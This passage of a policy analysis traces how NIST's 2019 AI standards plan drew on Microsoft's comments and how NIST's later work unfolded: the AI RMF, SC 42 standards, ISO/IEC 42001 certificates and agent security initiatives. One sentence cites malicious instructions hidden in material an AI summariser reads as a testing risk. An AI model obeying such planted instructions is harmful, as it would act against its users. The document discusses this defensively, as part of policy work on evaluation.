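The evidence that NIST drew on Microsoft's response is strongest where the final plan uses distinctive wording that was absent from the draft. In comment 3, Microsoft described governance standards as "equally applicable to AI as they are to other technologies". The final plan contains that phrase within a run of 18 identical words, and the next sentence also follows Microsoft's closely, so coincidence is not a plausible explanation. The sentences on the variety of standards bodies and on specialists in law and ethics are nearly as persuasive.

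By contrast, the change from "Lead" to "Advance" is weak evidence that NIST followed Microsoft's advice. NIST did not use Microsoft's suggested wording, and it also softened "Lead in benchmarking efforts" to "Spur benchmarking efforts", which Microsoft had not requested. NIST may simply have decided that it had promised too much federal leadership in the draft.

NIST's *Public Comments* (2019) lists 43 submissions on the draft, including Microsoft's on 17 July and those from ITI, BSA, IEEE and IBM on 19 July. Google and ANSI had answered the original request but are not on this list. BSA asked for none of Microsoft's edits. Another commenter could still have submitted some of the same text, especially because companies and trade associations can share drafts. The wording alone therefore cannot prove that NIST took it from Microsoft's submission.

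NIST's list gives names and dates but no replies or reasons. In the plan, NIST credited discussions among federal agencies for some of its text on tools, but acknowledged comments on the draft only in general terms. The final text can show that NIST adopted a suggestion, but not whether the argument persuaded NIST, the sentence was convenient, or NIST had already planned a similar change.

NIST did borrow wording from others. Three organisations that work on the risks of technology, the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity, the Center for the Governance of AI and the Future of Life Institute, jointly sent ten comments. Their *Comment Template for Draft Plan for Federal Engagement in Developing Technical Standards* (2019) proposed a new point of consensus, that standards should help AI systems work "in a robust, secure and safe way throughout their life cycles". NIST added the sentence word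 for word. It also added security to a list of things to test, as they had asked.

The three organisations had less success with their more critical comments. They wanted NIST to delete a statement that system owners ultimately decide which risks to accept, since other people may bear the consequences. NIST kept the statement but added users alongside owners, and limited their discretion to what "existing regulations and policies" allow. It also kept the idea that the role of ethics in a standard should depend on the degree of risk, which the organisations had wanted to remove or rewrite. NIST adopted close versions of two of their ten comments, so they did somewhat worse than Microsoft, but the numbers are too small and the requests too different to show favouritism.

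Ponikvar (2019), of the Department of Homeland Security, asked for still smaller edits: a hyphen in "agreed-upon", the removal of an extraneous word and a comma after "facial recognition systems". NIST made the first two and declined the comma. A private commenter, Clouse (2019), worried that a column headed "Available" would make further work on standards look unimportant. NIST kept the heading but added a footnote explaining that the available standards were subject to revision.

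NIST also quoted two organisations at length in text boxes, which appear in both the draft and the final plan. Microsoft was not one of them. The Center for Data Innovation explained how standards can guide developers and help people compare AI systems. IEEE, whose response NIST listed under IEEE-USA, argued that formal bodies provide stability, consortia cope with rapid change and open source projects involve the wider community, so all of them need to work together. IEEE's argument supports a plan that spreads federal effort across many bodies.

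### How observers saw industry's role

*NIST Requests Information on AI Standards* (2019), a law firm's notice to companies published before the workshop, called the comment period "a key opportunity" to engage on how the government would define and begin to address regulatory issues such as explainability and bias. The notice thus presented a consultation on voluntary standards as an early chance to shape regulation. The trade publication MeriTalk (2019) covered the July draft more plainly, mostly repeating NIST's press release and listing the four recommendations.

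The trade group BSA supported deeper federal engagement but complained that the draft plan contained no specific process for coordinating with people outside the government. It wanted a working group or advisory committee where officials would report on their standards work and companies could respond. In the final plan, NIST asked the new coordinator to maintain "a robust feedback loop" with standards bodies but did not create a formal channel for companies.

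## What became of Microsoft's recommendations after 2019?

NIST has done most of its AI standards work in SC 42, as Microsoft wanted, and Microsoft has since earned a certificate under one of the committee's standards. But the first of those standards arrived years later than Microsoft expected. In the meantime, NIST wrote its own risk framework with Microsoft's support. NIST now also drafts text for future standards.

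### The risk framework that Congress ordered

In the defence authorisation law for fiscal year 2021, Congress directed NIST to work with public and private organisations to develop a voluntary risk management framework for trustworthy AI. According to NIST's *A Report to Congress*, dated March 2022, the framework had to cover how to develop trustworthy systems, assess them and reduce their risks, and establish common definitions for properties such as explainability, fairness and robustness.

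NIST published the first version of the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) in January 2023. Its four functions are "govern", "map", "measure" and "manage". An organisation sets policies and responsibilities, identifies what a system is for and whom it might harm, and then measures and manages those risks.

In 2019, Microsoft said that any controls-based standard for AI risk should come from an international body and not from NIST alone. Yet in September 2021, it welcomed NIST's project and asked for a framework that described outcomes. It opposed fine-grained requirements, such as rules on what a dataset must contain, because it expected the technology to make them outdated.

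Microsoft also wanted the framework to reflect the different roles of the company that develops an AI system and the organisation that deploys it. In its example, a restaurant that buys Microsoft's text analysis service could use it to find praise in customer reviews, which carries little risk, or to scan job applicants' CVs for key words, which could do more harm. The developer often cannot see which use the customer has chosen. This is a real difficulty, but a company that sells general-purpose services also benefits if its customers carry much of the responsibility.

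Microsoft's support for the AI RMF looks like a change of position, because a national agency was leading the work and the framework would cover much of what Microsoft had assigned to an international standard. The law made the distinction between a framework and a standard less clear by directing NIST to "identify and provide standards" as part of the framework.

But Microsoft could reply that it had been consistent. The AI RMF is voluntary guidance, no standards body approved it, and NIST did not write it as a set of controls for auditors to check. Microsoft had praised NIST's Cybersecurity Framework in 2019, and in 2021 it asked NIST to follow the same structure.

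The second reading fits the documents better, though not perfectly. Microsoft (2022) proposed new entries under "govern" in its comments on the second draft. One would have an organisation complete an impact assessment for relevant AI systems, and another would have it keep an inventory of them. An auditor could check whether an organisation had done either. Microsoft was therefore willing to let NIST write provisions that look a lot like controls, so long as they stayed voluntary. It also had little to gain from opposing a project that Congress had already ordered.

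In both sets of comments, Microsoft pressed NIST to align the framework with international standards. In 2022 it pointed to particular sections of ISO/IEC 23894, SC 42's guidance on AI risk management, which it expected to be final soon. It also encouraged NIST to share its work on the AI RMF with the people writing international standards. According to NIST's *The International AI Standards Landscape* (2026), slides from a March webinar, some standards now refer explicitly to the AI RMF. NIST also offers "crosswalks", which match parts of the framework to those of other frameworks and standards.

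### SC 42's late start and Microsoft's certificates

Microsoft had expected SC 42 to complete its foundational standards in autumn 2019, but the committee's terminology standard, ISO/IEC 22989, came out in 2022. In September 2022, the risk guidance was still in final draft, and ISO/IEC 42005, a standard on assessing the impact of AI systems, was at an early stage.

The delay weakened Microsoft's idea of using these standards as the baseline for American policy. Congress defined AI in the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, before SC 42 had finished its own definition. Under the Act, an AI system makes "predictions, recommendations or decisions" that influence real or virtual environments. ISO/IEC 22989 lists "content" first among its examples of a system's outputs. It is debatable whether the Act covers an image generator, but the ISO definition clearly does. NIST used a third wording in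 the AI RMF, even though the ISO definition was available by then. So the United States did not adopt a single baseline even for the most basic term. NIST is now contributing to an amendment of ISO/IEC 22989 on generative AI.

Microsoft did better with ISO/IEC 42001, a management standard published in 2023. Under it, an organisation sets up a system of policies and processes for developing and using AI responsibly, and an outside auditor can check whether the organisation follows them. The standard does not set how accurate a particular model must be. It comes close to what Microsoft wanted in 2019 as a way to demonstrate good practice.

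*Microsoft 365 Copilot Achieves ISO/IEC 42001:2023 Certification* (Bell, 2025) announced in March 2025 that Microsoft's AI assistant for office software had met the ISO standard. Mastermind, an accredited certification body, issued the certificate. Bell, who works for Microsoft, also described the company's internal programme as having the same four functions as NIST's AI RMF. Microsoft thus organises its work around NIST's framework and uses the ISO standard to prove this to customers. *Microsoft leads the way earning CSA STAR for AI 42001* (Vaiti, 2025) reported that in November 2025 the company added a certification from the Cloud Security Alliance, which combines ISO/IEC 42001 with further disclosures.

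These certificates are evidence of how Microsoft manages Copilot, but a well-managed product can still give wrong answers. Certification may also have moved ahead of the science behind it. NIST's March 2026 slides listed conformity assessment (checking whether somebody meets a standard) among the topics that need more scientific work or maturity before standardisation. NIST was contributing to an SC 42 project on certification schemes for AI.

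The same slides list 15 standards projects to which NIST contributes, 14 of which belong to SC 42 or its joint working groups. They cover subjects such as synthetic data, reliability and "red-teaming", in which testers try to make a system misbehave. NIST also supplies the editor for a standard format for reporting AI incidents. In 2019 NIST refused to single out any standards body, but its staff now concentrate on SC 42, the one that Microsoft recommended.

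NIST's ranking of topics by readiness is also close to Microsoft's 2019 advice. NIST considers terminology, testing methods, security and privacy ready for standardisation and urgently in need of it. It places explainability, on which Microsoft had urged caution seven years earlier, in the least mature group, which needs "significant foundational work".

However, the purpose of the work has become more openly competitive. NIST's information technology laboratory aims to make the United States "preeminent" in AI standards and to combat the growing influence of adversaries. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 calls for using American positions in standards bodies to "counter authoritarian influence". SC 42's members include China, and the committee is less likely to produce the common rules Microsoft wanted if governments are trying to defeat each other's proposals.

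### How agencies carried out the plan

Microsoft had asked the whole government, not only NIST, to take part in standards work. The government set up the coordination that the 2019 plan called for. An interagency subcommittee created the post of AI Standards Coordinator and chose Elham Tabassi, chief of staff of NIST's information technology laboratory, to fill it. In April 2021, a working group of agency representatives began sharing information and coordinating the government's positions on draft standards.

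The results by March 2022 were modest. Tabassi's office had sent agencies a questionnaire about their needs and current involvement in AI standards. Nearly all said AI was relevant to their work, but NIST told Congress that their direct participation was "minimal". Some agencies wanted to do more but lacked the resources. Others said their needs were so varied that coordination was difficult. The admission of minimal participation deserves more weight than the report's long list of achievements, because NIST was describing its own progress to the legislators who had praised the plan. The list also includes research grants and workshops only loosely connected to standards.

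The career path that the plan promised for standards experts was also unfinished. NIST was still working with the government's personnel office on a job classification for AI specialists.

The questionnaire served as a small gap analysis of the government's needs, but Microsoft had wanted an analysis of the standards themselves. NIST was about to begin a year-long study of China's role in international standards bodies over the previous decade. It would look at how many leadership positions China held and the quality of its participation.

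### What Microsoft still wanted in 2024

Microsoft (2024) restated its views on standards in a letter of 2 February, answering a NIST request that followed President Joe Biden's executive order on AI. By then it had publicly committed to implementing the AI RMF. It kept most of its 2019 positions but softened some.

| Subject | Microsoft in 2019 | Microsoft in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| NIST's role | Join existing bodies and avoid setting standards | Act as a stakeholder and "neutral convenor", and help prepare material for standards |
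| Where to work | SC 42 first | A broad range of formal bodies, consortia and open source projects |
| National or international | Prefer international standards | Use international standards "whenever possible" |
| Gaps | NIST finds them and international bodies fill them | NIST may fill some itself with guidance, tools or infrastructure |
| Sector standards | Premature as a major investment | A category of its own, which should draw on the horizontal standards |
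| Open source | An alternative route to interoperability | A complement to standards and a possible source for them |

The most important change is on gaps, where Microsoft was now clearly comfortable with a more active NIST. It told NIST to specify what role NIST would play in closing them, and said that some might benefit from NIST's own work. One passage also mentioned NIST's "standards-setting role", although Microsoft had warned five years earlier against NIST becoming a standards-setting organisation. A passing phrase in a long letter is weak evidence of a new policy, and elsewhere Microsoft told NIST to contribute proposals to international bodies and avoid developing related national standards.

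Microsoft had also found a better argument against fixed metrics than the pace of technology. It compared a system that summarises tables of sales data with one that summarises email. Both may face the same risk, such as malicious instructions hidden in the material they read. But no single test input works for both, so a tester who sends them the same questions will mostly get error messages from one of them. Microsoft concluded that a single "standard metric set" was hard to envision. This is a good argument against identical test questions, though a regulator could still require the makers of both systems to test for the same risk and publish how they did it.

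Microsoft added that public benchmarks can mislead when test data leak into a model's training data. A newer NIST project may help. Kelley (2026), in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*, reported in July on an "AI Technology Evaluation" that will provide exclusive data to grade models in selected areas. In 2019, Microsoft had suggested reference datasets for companies to use themselves. Exclusive data are harder to train on in advance, but they make companies depend more on NIST for the test.

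### NIST begins to draft standards

In March 2025, NIST announced a pilot project to write "zero drafts" of AI standards, which are preliminary texts that it will submit to a standards body as proposals. NIST's *Extended Outline* (2025) says these drafts should be "as thorough as possible". NIST had heard repeatedly that AI standards were needed quickly and required a wider range of expertise than standards committees usually attract, so it decided to gather opinions before the formal process begins.

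For each zero draft, NIST chooses a topic after consultation, publishes an outline, collects comments, writes a full draft, revises it and submits the result to a standards body. The pilot covers two topics. One is how to test and evaluate AI systems, for which NIST had published an outline by July 2026. The other, public documentation of AI models and datasets, is further along. *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), the first public draft on this topic, came out that month, and NIST took comments until 16 September. The draft lists the information that developers should or could publish. Microsoft already had its own template for describing datasets in 2019, so it has something to contribute to the draft and a reason to care about its details.

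NIST does only part of the job of a standards-setting organisation. It picks the subject, writes the text and decides which comments to accept. A committee that starts with a complete draft will probably keep much of its structure, if only to save time. But NIST cannot turn the draft into a consensus standard. The standards body has to accept the project, and its members can rewrite the text, as NIST expects them to. Microsoft's 2024 letter had urged NIST to help produce "pre-standardization materials" and to put proposals to international bodies, and the zero drafts fit that description.

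If no standards body took up a draft, NIST could drop it, or companies and agencies might use it anyway because NIST had written it. The second outcome would be much closer to what Microsoft opposed in 2019.

### Standards for AI agents

NIST has moved faster on AI agents, which can act on their own, such as by writing and running code or managing somebody's email. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) leads the work. ANSI's *Mitigating Risks of AI Agent Systems* (2026) describes CAISI, formerly the US AI Safety Institute, as industry's primary government contact for testing and joint research on commercial AI. In January 2026, CAISI asked for information on agent security that it might use to produce technical guidelines and best practices, according to the Federal Register (2026).

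A month later CAISI launched a broader programme. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* explains that without confidence that agents are reliable and can work together, companies may face a fragmented market and slow adoption. The programme supports industry-led standards, open source protocols for communication between agents, and research on agents' security and identity.

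In its 2019 filing, Microsoft anticipated the use of open source projects for interoperability, and the National Science Foundation now invests in open source protocols for agents. Microsoft also wanted a gap analysis. NIST says in *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) that it conducts gap analyses for agents and uses them to produce voluntary guidelines, which then inform industry's standards. The guidelines go beyond what Microsoft had proposed.

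NIST has continued to issue guidance of this kind. In November 2026 it requested comments on a draft titled *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*. The notice refers to "CAISSI", which appears to be a new name for the centre.

Microsoft was among the companies that answered CAISI's January request. Wallsten and Oh Lam (2026), in *Securing AI Agent Systems*, summarised more than 80 responses for the Technology Policy Institute, a think tank. They found that the most common position, supported by Microsoft, Amazon and ITI among others, was that NIST should extend its existing frameworks to cover agents rather than build a new one. These frameworks include the AI RMF and SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security and privacy controls.

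If Microsoft wants NIST to add controls for agents to that catalogue, it has moved somewhat away from its 2019 position on controls-based standards. The change would be limited, because the catalogue already exists and security is only one part of AI risk. Wallsten and Oh Lam also group several companies and frameworks together, so Microsoft may have emphasized some of the frameworks more than others.

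They also report that Microsoft and Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, both argued that federal definitions of a security incident do not fit cases where an authorised agent causes harm. For example, an agent with permission to manage a company's files might delete the wrong ones. The company would lose data even though nobody had broken in.

Wallsten and Oh Lam doubt that voluntary guidance stays voluntary in practice. They expect courts to use a published NIST standard as a benchmark for reasonable care, and agencies and insurers to write it into their own requirements. The design NIST chose for identifying agents would then become the default, giving the company behind it a lasting advantage. They predict this without citing any cases in which it has happened. They also think the market is currently too fragmented for one company to dictate the result. If they are right, whether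 NIST calls its text a framework, a guideline or a standard matters less than Microsoft suggested in 2019.
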